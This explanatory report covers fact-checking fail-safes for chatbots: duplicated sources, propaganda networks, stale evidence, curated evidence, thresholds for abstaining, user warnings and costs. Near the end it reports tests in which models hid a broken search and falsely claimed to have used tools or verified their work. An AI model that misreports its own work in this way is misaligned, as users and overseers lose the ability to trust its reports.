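A checker can fail by counting copied pages as independent evidence. Suppose a page is ten times as likely to give 1931 if that year is right as if it is wrong. If two writers looked up the year separately and both give 1931, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by 100. But if the second writer copied the first, the second page would give 1931 whether or not it was right, so the odds rise only by a factor of ten, however many copies the search finds.

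A checker can look for signs of copying, such as identical wording, the same unusual mistake or links to one original, and count each group of copies as one source. Rewritten articles make this harder. The Next Web's opinion article *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) argues that chatbots often cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies instead of the original reports.

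Some publishers exploit this weakness. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tracks a Russian group of websites called the Pravda network. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that, 24% of the time, ten leading chatbots either repeated the network's claim or gave no answer.

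Propagandists can also impersonate a trusted publisher. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Meta AI, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video made to look like the magazine's. A checker that rated sources by name would have accepted the claim unless it also searched the magazine's own site and found no such report.

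### How often chatbots repeat false news claims

NewsGuard regularly tests how leading chatbots respond to false claims that are spreading in the news. Its testers use three kinds of prompt. An innocent prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malign prompt imitates someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard says it uses the last two because some real users are looking for support for their beliefs or producing propaganda.

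NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. It ran the test again in May, but the public page for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) does not include a rate. NewsGuard chooses only claims that it knows to be false and already in circulation, and some of its prompts ask for the falsehood, so the January figure doesn't measure how often chatbots' answers about the news are false.

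In NewsGuard's best-known comparison, chatbots gave more false answers but also more correct ones, because they had almost stopped declining to answer. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they began to search the web. The share of answers that debunked the claim must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%.

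Results also swing from month to month. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July 2025, compared with 35% in August. Each round uses about ten claims, so one unusually convincing hoax can change the average considerably. The later drop to 28% in January 2026 is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

NPR's more recent test, run with NewsGuard in July 2026, left out the malign prompts. The testers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

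NPR also put the questions to search engines and counted the cases where the relevant links on the first page gave only false information. Chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions in normal use and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures contained useful context. The test is still a fair comparison for someone who has come across one of these claims and wants to look it up.

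Smaller mistakes in a question seem harder to catch. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about recent news, for example attributing a statement to the wrong person. Accuracy for the four main models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article about the same study, adds that Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false premises but answered 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 detected 59% but answered 70% correctly, often because its search found the right facts anyway. A developer would therefore need to measure how often a checker detects false premises separately from how often the final answer is right.

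### Old, new and inaccessible evidence

A page that was accurate last year can be wrong today. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots before the American elections that November. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

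An official page from an earlier election could fully support a wrong deadline. The checker therefore has to check the period a page covers as well as its content. The date at the top may not help, because publishers sometimes update a page but leave outdated facts on it.

Very recent events are a problem because nobody has yet published a reliable account of them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested this by asking ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its own articles on them.

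Before publication, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. After publication, the two Gemini models still did. Gemini 3.1 Pro still mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one of a May 2026 march, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

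Full Fact lists at least 20 items that one or more chatbots got wrong before it published its correction, but only six afterwards, and ChatGPT appears only in the first list. This suggests that corrections help, although other reporting and updates to the models could also explain the difference. The six later mistakes show that publishing a correction is not enough, because the system still has to start a search, find the correction and connect it to the picture or claim.

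According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, reports in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is often the case in the first hours after an event, so a checker will tend to be least reliable when a false claim is spreading fastest.

Other claims are true and well documented, but the checker can't reach the documents. The evidence may be in a paywalled article, a local archive or a company's private records. Publishers can also block AI companies' programs from reading their sites. In Suzgun and colleagues' test of news questions, 28.5% of Grok 4's answers cited the BBC, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5's and none of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The Stanford HAI article attributes much of this gap to the BBC's restrictions and how far each company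 complies with them. A developer that respects publishers' wishes may therefore end up with a weaker checker.

If the right source is missing, the system may use a similar one instead. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. A checker with the same search results could wrongly flag the BBC's figure as false.

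These false alarms would affect some users more than others. The chatbots averaged 79.3% accuracy on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on those from the other five BBC services. When they found the right source, they almost always extracted the right answer, so poor knowledge of Hindi was not the main cause of the gap. A fail-safe that deleted every claim it couldn't confirm would probably remove more true statements about India than about the United States.

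### What curated evidence adds

Developers could avoid some of these problems by giving the checker a collection of trusted documents. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, tested this with 15 models. The models had to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated each of more than 6,000 claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

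The researchers scored the models by macro F1. This computes an F1 score for each of the six ratings and averages them, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The models took the test under several conditions:

| Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|
| None, standard models | About 0.1 to 0.3 |
| None, reasoning models | 0.06 higher on average |
| Web search, GPT-4o | 0.50 higher than without search |
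| Web search, GPT-4o mini | 0.35 higher than without search |
| Web search, Gemini models | Lower than without search |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o | 0.90 |

In the last condition, a program searched about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the model the three, six or nine closest to the claim. This improved the models' scores by 233% on average. The Gemini models with search almost never cited a source, which may explain why searching did not help them.

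DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. Their experiment supports the conclusion about access better than the one about reasoning. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search placed the right summary among the top six for 98% of claims, so a model could get a high score by copying the verdict without weighing any evidence.

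The web search results have the same problem. In almost half of their answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. The paper calls the gains from search moderate, but an increase of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large, and part of it may have come from finding the answer online.

In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), Quelle and Bovet let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 search Google for evidence on 3,000 PolitiFact claims but removed PolitiFact's pages from the results. DeVerna and colleagues report that, even with search, accuracy in that study ranged from 0% to 86% on PolitiFact's six-point scale.

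Both studies used models that are now old, so they don't show how well a current model would judge the evidence for itself. The newer study is good evidence that a model can find an existing fact-check and apply it to a matching claim. That ability would be useful in a fail-safe, because the same falsehoods often return, but it wouldn't help with a claim that no fact-checker has examined.

### Who decides what is true

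A checker that rejects claims gives its operator some power over what users read. Full Fact (2025) describes a political version of this objection, which US Vice-President JD Vance made in a speech in Europe. He called "misinformation" an ugly Soviet-era word and suggested that people who use it want to tell others what to think. Full Fact strongly disagreed and argued that fact-checking does not restrict debate.

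Full Fact's reply is more convincing for a charity that publishes its fact-checks than for a checker built into a chatbot. Readers can compare a published fact-check with the claim it criticises, but if a chatbot deletes a claim from its draft, the user never learns that the claim was there. The operator also chooses which sources the checker relies on, and a bias in that choice could affect millions of answers.

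The PolitiFact study partly supports this concern. Nearly 99% of the sources cited by the GPT models with search had a "Generally Credible" rating from NewsGuard, according to Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. But the sources leaned left, judging by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them. DeVerna and colleagues could not tell whether the models, their search tools or the mix of reliable material online caused this. Conservative users might still reasonably ask who rated the sources and how.

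Governments can influence a checker too. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A checker that treated the main newspapers in such a country as reliable could enforce the government's account.

One reply is to show users the passage behind a correction, with its publisher and date, so they can judge the verdict themselves. Most people will probably not read the passage, but journalists and researchers can, and they could expose a pattern of bad decisions.

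A developer can also check only verifiable details, such as dates, figures and quotations, and not opinions. This avoids many political disputes, although figures can be contentious too. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, describes a test question about the share of US households with children in which a child goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The answer scored as correct was "less than 1%", based on official data that put the figure at 0.19%.

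The wording of that question largely determines the answer. Asking how many families struggled to afford food at some point in the year would give a much higher number, and both numbers could be accurate. A checker that compared the two would report an error where there was none. It should first confirm that the draft and the source measure the same thing.

When good sources disagree, a checker can report the disagreement. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. But if a checker reported every disagreement, anyone could make a settled fact look doubtful by publishing enough denials. So the operator has to judge which sources are credible and independent enough to count.

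The placement of a caveat also matters. In its answer about the Ukrainian soldiers, Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse repeating the falsehood several times first.

These replies don't remove the operator's power, but neither would leaving out the checker, because developers already choose the training data and search tools that shape each draft. Although the objection is a good reason not to delete disputed claims silently, it hardly justifies leaving a plainly wrong date in an answer.

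### True statements that mislead together

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a biography says that Edith Marlow left Manchester in 1975 and that the university began investigating missing research funds the same year. Both claims are true, but the investigation concerned another department. A checker that tests each claim separately would pass both, even though many readers would conclude that Marlow was a suspect.

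Leaving out a fact can have the same effect. In the European broadcasters' news study, journalists found that 14% of the answers lacked necessary context, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a ten-week test of leading chatbots on 22 questions, including some about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Several models described rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

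Human fact-checkers take omissions into account. PolitiFact's definition of "True" requires that nothing significant is missing, and "Half True" covers claims that are partly accurate but leave out important details. A checker that uses only "supported", "contradicted" and "not found" has no label for omissions.

A developer could have the model list what a typical reader would conclude from the whole answer, then check those conclusions as if the answer had stated them. In the example, it might list "Marlow was suspected of taking research funds" and find no source for it. This would probably raise more false alarms, because the model would have to guess what readers will infer. It would also give the operator more discretion than a check of names and dates.

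A narrower test might be enough for the British rules. If the source includes "in England" and the draft omits it, the checker can flag the omission without predicting what a reader will think.

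## What the system should do when a claim fails

A check helps the user only if the system acts on the result. In the invented biography of the chemist Edith Marlow, the draft credits her with the Harding Medal, but the best passage in the search results records only that her colleague Ruth Kerr received it for work with Marlow. The system can rewrite this claim, delete it, mark it as unverified, pass it to a person or decline to answer. The choice depends mainly on how likely the claim is to be true and how much harm an error would do.

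### Five responses to one failed claim

| Response | What the user might read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | "Kerr received the Harding Medal for her work with Marlow." | The new sentence may contain a new error |
| Delete | Nothing about the medal | The user may lose a true fact |
| Mark | "Marlow won the Harding Medal (no source found)." | The user may remember the claim and ignore the mark |
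| Decline | "I couldn't establish whether Marlow won the medal." | The system may withhold an answer it had right |
| Pass to a person | A later answer, after an editor has looked into it | Delay and cost, and the editor may approve it out of habit |

Rewriting works best when a source contradicts the draft, because the source then supplies the replacement. For example, the system can change Marlow's birth year from 1931 to 1913. No passage shows whether she won the medal, so a model told to fix that claim may write that she and Kerr shared it, which is a new fabrication. Rewriting after a false alarm is worse, because it can turn a true statement into a false one, as when RARR changed a correct "NBC" to "MeTV".

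*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a way to rate how reliable a chatbot seems to its users, warns that a model may respond to correction by going along with it rather than really correcting its error. The same could happen inside a fail-safe if the model changes a sentence because the checker rejected it, without having found the right answer. The system should therefore check every rewrite as it would a new draft.

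Deleting a failed claim works for minor details, but it can mislead a user who asked about that detail. Someone who asks which prizes Marlow won and reads nothing about a medal may conclude that she won none. Deletion can also affect sentences that depend on the claim. If the next sentence begins "The prize paid for her laboratory", "the prize" now refers to nothing, and the sentence still implies the doubtful claim.

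Declining is more honest in that case, and the system can decline to make one claim and still write the rest of the biography. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of many subjects, recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model declines to answer and tells the user where to find reliable information. For Marlow, the model could point to the awarding society's list of medal winners.

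Passing a claim to a person makes sense for a publisher or law firm with staff who can investigate, but it is less practical for a public chatbot. OpenAI uses a similar safeguard for actions, instructing its models to get the user's approval before certain purchases and messages. In adversarial tests of simulated office work, these instructions reduced the rate of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. But a user who has just asked about Marlow's medal can't confirm the answer the way they can confirm that they want to buy something.

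### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for deciding whether to answer or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

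This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain when its confidence is below t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. At exactly 75%, three right answers earn just enough to pay for one wrong one. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

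In a fail-safe, p should be the probability that the claim is true given the checker's verdict. The checker in the earlier example catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If it flags a claim by a model that gets 5% of its claims wrong, the claim is still about 54% likely to be true. That is below t = 0.75, so the system should withhold it. If the model gets only 1% of its claims wrong, a flagged claim is about 86% likely to be true, and the system should keep it, perhaps with a mark. Deleting every flagged claim would make the better model's answers worse by this measure.

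The threshold should also depend on the subject. With t = 0.9, where the penalty for an error is 9 points, the system should withhold the flagged claim in both cases. That threshold might suit a claim about a drug dose, while a lower one would be enough for a pub quiz answer.

The rule depends on a good estimate of p, and asking the model how confident it is may not provide one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that self-reported confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones across families of models. For DeepSeek at a low reasoning setting, average confidence was nearly the same for both. A developer would do better to test the whole system on claims with known answers and measure how often flagged claims are true.

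### Putting error penalties into benchmarks

Most benchmarks in effect penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention, so they reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, using leaderboards from June 2025, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

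One proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, and to add such penalties to benchmarks that developers already care about, such as the programming test SWE-bench. Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an "open rubric" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the proposal published in *Nature*.

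One of their experiments shows why it matters whether the model knows the rules for guessing. As in the older SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was lower, at 16.0% against 20.6%. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini knew at least as much as o4-mini, but its ordinary accuracy score had been lower because it abstained more often.

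In a second experiment, four larger models used a simple self-check in which they answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The self-check lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy but raised it with open rubrics at all four penalties tested, from 0 to 9. This supports the argument that scoring affects which safeguards developers adopt. However, the comparison at zero penalty is not quite fair, because the system there chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and a developer could do the same on an ordinary benchmark.

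The proposal has other weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to account for penalties in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. GPT-5-mini's rate of non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when instructed to guess, which shows how much its behaviour depends on the wording. The scoring also treats a date that is off by a day the same as one off by a century, and it has no category for a sensible answer with a warning.

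Models also have trouble following the thresholds. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four larger models scored below zero without the self-check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds failed to make them behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a training method to fix this. It also criticises training with one fixed penalty, because the model then can't adapt to users who want different levels of caution.

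Evaluators have adopted part of the idea. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to a threshold of 50%. Specialised tests such as AA-Omniscience also report wrong answers separately from abstentions. However, the May 2026 *Nature* paper still suggests adding stated penalties to mainstream benchmarks. Its survey of leaderboards was almost a year old by then, so it may have missed some changes.

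### How many right answers abstention costs

The published scores from the *Nature* experiment can also be used to calculate how many right answers were lost to the self-check. The figures below are per 100 SimpleQA questions and use the scores without a stated penalty.

| Model | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
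| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

For all four models, this trade is worth making if the harm of a wrong answer is at least slightly more than half the benefit of a right one. Most users would probably agree that wrong answers to factual questions do that much harm. But SimpleQA is hard, and without the check these models got 28% to 47% of its questions wrong. Errors are rarer in everyday use, so the trade would probably be worse there.

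Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show how quickly the loss of right answers grows when a developer wants very few errors. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with a confidence score that separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 answers, the model would lose about 39 right ones to avoid 20 or so errors, or nearly two for each error.

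At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range found for realistic factual questions, the loss falls to about 28%, or roughly one right answer lost per error avoided. The loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. The simulation illustrates the problem and does not measure any particular product. Its AUROC values are similar to those of the self-checks in earlier experiments, though checks against sources can do better.

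Under the threshold rule, avoiding the last few errors means withholding the most right answers for each error avoided. If the system's confidence estimates are accurate, an answer just below a threshold of 0.75 is right about three times out of four, so withholding four such answers loses about three right ones to avoid one error. For answers just below a threshold of 0.9, the system loses about nine right answers for each error it avoids.

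A high abstention rate is not necessarily excessive, though. *KGHaluBench* warns that over-abstaining limits a model's usefulness, citing GPT-5-mini, which declined 49.67% of the questions. But that rate doesn't show how many of those questions the model would have answered correctly. In the *Nature* experiment, telling GPT-5-mini to guess produced 5.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 55.9 more wrong ones, or about ten additional errors for each additional right answer.

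A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random would lower the rate without improving any decision. Developers should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, so that buyers can see how many right answers were lost with each gain in reliability.

### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

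Yona and colleagues would have the model express its uncertainty when it doubts an answer, which would keep much of the information lost by abstaining. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. Abstaining on all 100 avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. If the model instead says "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure," the user still gets the answer and is warned that it may be wrong.

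The doubt a model expresses has to vary with its confidence, because if it hedges every answer, users can't tell which answers are less reliable. Yona and colleagues want the wording to reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Estimating that likelihood is easier than determining whether an answer is true, but the model would still state a well-learned falsehood confidently.

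They also consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers, which is related to the commercial fear that people would leave a cautious chatbot. They reply that a model can express doubt about one date or one line of code without interrupting the rest. That seems right for a long answer, where a short note beside the medal claim would barely slow the reader, though it is less certain that the note would help.

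Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this kind of hedging. They ranked responses by three measures of the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If the measures had identified errors well, hedging only some responses would have worked best. In most settings, hedging all or none did at least as well, and the gains were usually tiny. The test used other language models as readers, so it is only indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that doubt based on a self-check may not point users to the claims that are false.

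### What users do with warnings and explanations

The same researchers also tested whether a model's explanation helps readers judge its answer. They gave 19 undergraduates answers to competition-style maths problems, some with the model's explanation and some without. The students correctly judged whether an answer was right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them.

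The difference and the group are both too small to show that explanations do harm. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the gap is about four judgements out of 152. But the explanations clearly didn't help these students much. A maths explanation is also easier to check than a factual one, because a reader can redo a calculation but can't work out from an explanation alone whether Marlow won a medal.

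For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as readers. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers and, within each group, to answers the reader had judged correctly without the explanation and answers it had misjudged. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Explanations from more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because the explanations for their wrong answers were more convincing. Users may therefore find it harder to spot the errors that more accurate models still make.

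On factual questions, adding outside information to a model's explanations helped more consistently than rewriting them in a simpler or more structured style. Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the explanations of three small models, then marked the doubtful claims in the text. This raised scores in all six comparisons, by 0.026 to 0.086. Marking specific claims is therefore more promising than making the whole answer sound doubtful, provided that the checker has information that the model being checked lacks.

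People still have to pay attention to the mark. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent one question from a prepared set and received false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the falsehoods was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

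Participants found the more conversational chatbot more credible, even when its answer was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar also varied whether and how participants could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a button to check the answer before going on, some could click it if they wished, and some had no way to check. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to check did so.

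This is good evidence against relying on a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes". The evidence for the button is weaker, because people who clicked it may already have been more suspicious than those who didn't. And since every participant received false information, the experiment can't show whether the button would also make people doubt correct answers.

The result supports building the check into the system. If about half of users don't click an optional button, offering only the button leaves them with the error. A fail-safe that corrects or withholds a claim before it appears also protects those users, although a button that opens the source still helps people who want to judge the evidence themselves.

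### Whether a "verified" label would make users careless

A "verified" label could have the opposite effect to a warning. Zhu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which AI explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether or not it was right. A "verified" label might well do the same, though studies of explanations can't show how strong the effect would be.

The checker in the earlier example misses 20 of the first model's 100 errors, so users who trusted the label completely would miss those 20 too. Without the checker, users would have to find 80 of the errors to do as well. Few people check that thoroughly, so most would be better off with the checker even if the label made them careless. A lawyer who normally looks up every citation could be worse off if they relied on the label instead.

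Without the label, the checker would leave the same 20 errors, but users would have more reason to keep looking for them. The best reason to show a verdict is that it can direct users to the claims that most need their attention, which favours marking the claims that fail instead of those that pass. Even then, some users may assume that unmarked claims have been approved.

If a developer labels claims that pass, the label should describe the check. "This paper exists" is accurate after a database lookup, but "verified" suggests that the paper also supports the claim. A label on a whole answer is riskier because it appears to cover opinions, omissions and claims that the system never checked. A link to the supporting passage beside each claim implies less, and the user can follow it to check the claim.

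### When the check cannot run

The system may be unable to check a claim because a search service is down, a database refuses the request, or it has used up its search allowance. This is different from searching properly and finding no support. If the system treats the failure as a pass, users receive unchecked claims that look checked. If it treats the failure as a rejection, a short outage could make it delete most of the facts from its answers.

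When the system can't search, it can use the threshold rule to decide whether to give a claim. An unchecked claim is only as reliable as the model's usual answers to that kind of question. If those answers are right 95% of the time, the system can give a birth date that needs 75% confidence, with a note that it couldn't search, but it should withhold a drug dose that needs 99%. It could also run a self-check in the meantime, but it should not present that as a substitute for looking at a source.

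The model may not mention the failure on its own. In OpenAI's broken-search test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test that OpenAI later ran on its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the failure nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

These are large improvements, but a ratio doesn't show how common the problem is. Ten times as often could mean 50% against 5%, or 1% against 0.1%. OpenAI's own tests also deserve some caution. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card provided "barely any details" about a separate test, the company's internal hallucination benchmark, and left out even the number of test items.

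Another OpenAI test is even more relevant to a fail-safe. It uses coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty and counts misleading final reports, including false claims to have used a tool or verified the work. GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Because a model can falsely report a check, the system should not rely on the model alone to tell users whether one took place.

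Ordinary software can flag unchecked claims more reliably than the model can. The program that sends a search request can detect whether it received a reply, so it can add a "not checked" notice to each affected claim in the answer. The model could still explain what it was unable to confirm, but it could not remove the notice.

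## What checking costs in time and computing

An unchecked answer takes one call to a model. A source check adds searches, plus further calls to split the draft into claims and judge each one. Chatbots normally display words as the model generates them, but a system that checks the complete draft makes the user wait at least until the model has finished writing.

The computing cost of a source check is roughly

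total cost = draft + number of claims × (retrieval + verdict)

Checking a claim takes two steps. The first is retrieval, which finds evidence for the claim, and the second is the verdict, in which the checker reads that evidence and decides. The model writes the draft once, but every claim needs its own retrieval and verdict, so a long factual answer can take far more time and computing to check than to write.

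### A worked example at November 2026 prices

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $10 per million output tokens, which it writes. Suppose a user's prompt has 500 tokens and the draft has 800 tokens and 20 claims. For each claim, the checker reads 3,000 tokens of evidence and writes 100. These token counts are assumptions, and real ones vary widely.

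| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 500 × $2/million + 800 × $10/million | $0.009 |
| One verdict | 3,000 × $2/million + 100 × $10/million | $0.007 |
| 20 verdicts | 20 × $0.007 | $0.14 |
| 20 web searches | 20 × $0.01 | $0.20 |
| Total | | $0.349 |

The verdicts alone cost about 16 times as much as the draft. OpenAI also charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the usual token price for the text they return. The 3,000 tokens of evidence already include that text. With one search per claim, the checked answer costs about 39 times as much as the draft. With five searches per claim, as SAFE used, the search fees alone would come to $1.

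The example leaves out the cost of splitting the draft into claims, which would add roughly another cent. It also assumes that the checker writes only 100 tokens for each verdict. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each, the 20 verdicts would cost $0.32. But these are the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and its own costs are probably lower.

Cheaper models reduce the total cost, but not necessarily the cost of checking relative to drafting. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, on its overall index at about 15% of the cost per task. But if a developer uses the same model for the draft and the verdicts, a lower price reduces both costs by the same proportion, and the search fee stays the same. Using a cheaper model only for the checking does lower that relative cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as Sol, so if Astra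 wrote the draft and Sol checked it, the verdicts would cost about four times as much as the draft.

The cost of catching an error also depends on how often the model makes one. Each claim in the example costs $0.017 to search and judge. If 5% of claims are false and the checker catches 80% of them, it has to check an average of 25 claims to catch one error, at a cost of about $0.43. If only 1% are false, it has to check 125, at a cost of about $2.13. That is a low price for catching a wrong drug dose but a high one for catching a film's wrong release date.

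Self-checks avoid the search fee, but some still need a lot of computing. According to *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), methods that compare repeated answers to the same prompt multiply the cost of generating an answer by 5 to 20. Ten extra answers to the prompt in the example would cost $0.09, ten times as much as the draft. The system can generate them all at once, so the delay need not grow as much as the cost.

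### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured checks that take much less time and computing than in this example, mainly in systems that already had the evidence. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) tested a system that answers questions about a video and cites a time in the video for each claim. To check a claim, the system extracts the frame at that time and has a vision model describe it without access to the claim. A small entailment model then decides whether the description supports the claim.

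On a laptop, drafting an answer took 2.1 seconds per question and checking took 0.58 seconds per claim. The 12 test questions produced 40 claims, or about 3.3 each, so checking every claim adds about 1.9 seconds per question and nearly doubles the total time. Kumar concludes that checking is not the bottleneck, because one check takes about a quarter as long as drafting, but this compares checking one claim with drafting a whole answer. Unsupported claims may take longer to check, because the system tries neighbouring frames when the first one doesn't support the claim.

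The check was also fairly accurate in this small test. It flagged none of the 19 claims from factual questions and 11 of the 14 from questions with a false premise. Kumar examined the other three by hand and found them to be true. An earlier version showed the vision model both the frame and the claim and asked whether they matched. It flagged none of the 40 claims, so the time it took was wasted.

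*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost and running time of a system that checks whether peer reviewers' comments describe a paper correctly. The usual method has GPT-5.5 reread the whole paper, typically about 8,500 tokens, for each comment. In PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 receives only the comment and rewrites it as up to six explicit statements. A much cheaper "decision model", which returns a probability instead of writing text, then tests each statement against the paper. The comment receives the score of its weakest statement.

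The table shows results for 6,466 comments on papers about language processing. The time in the last row comes from a smaller, separate run.

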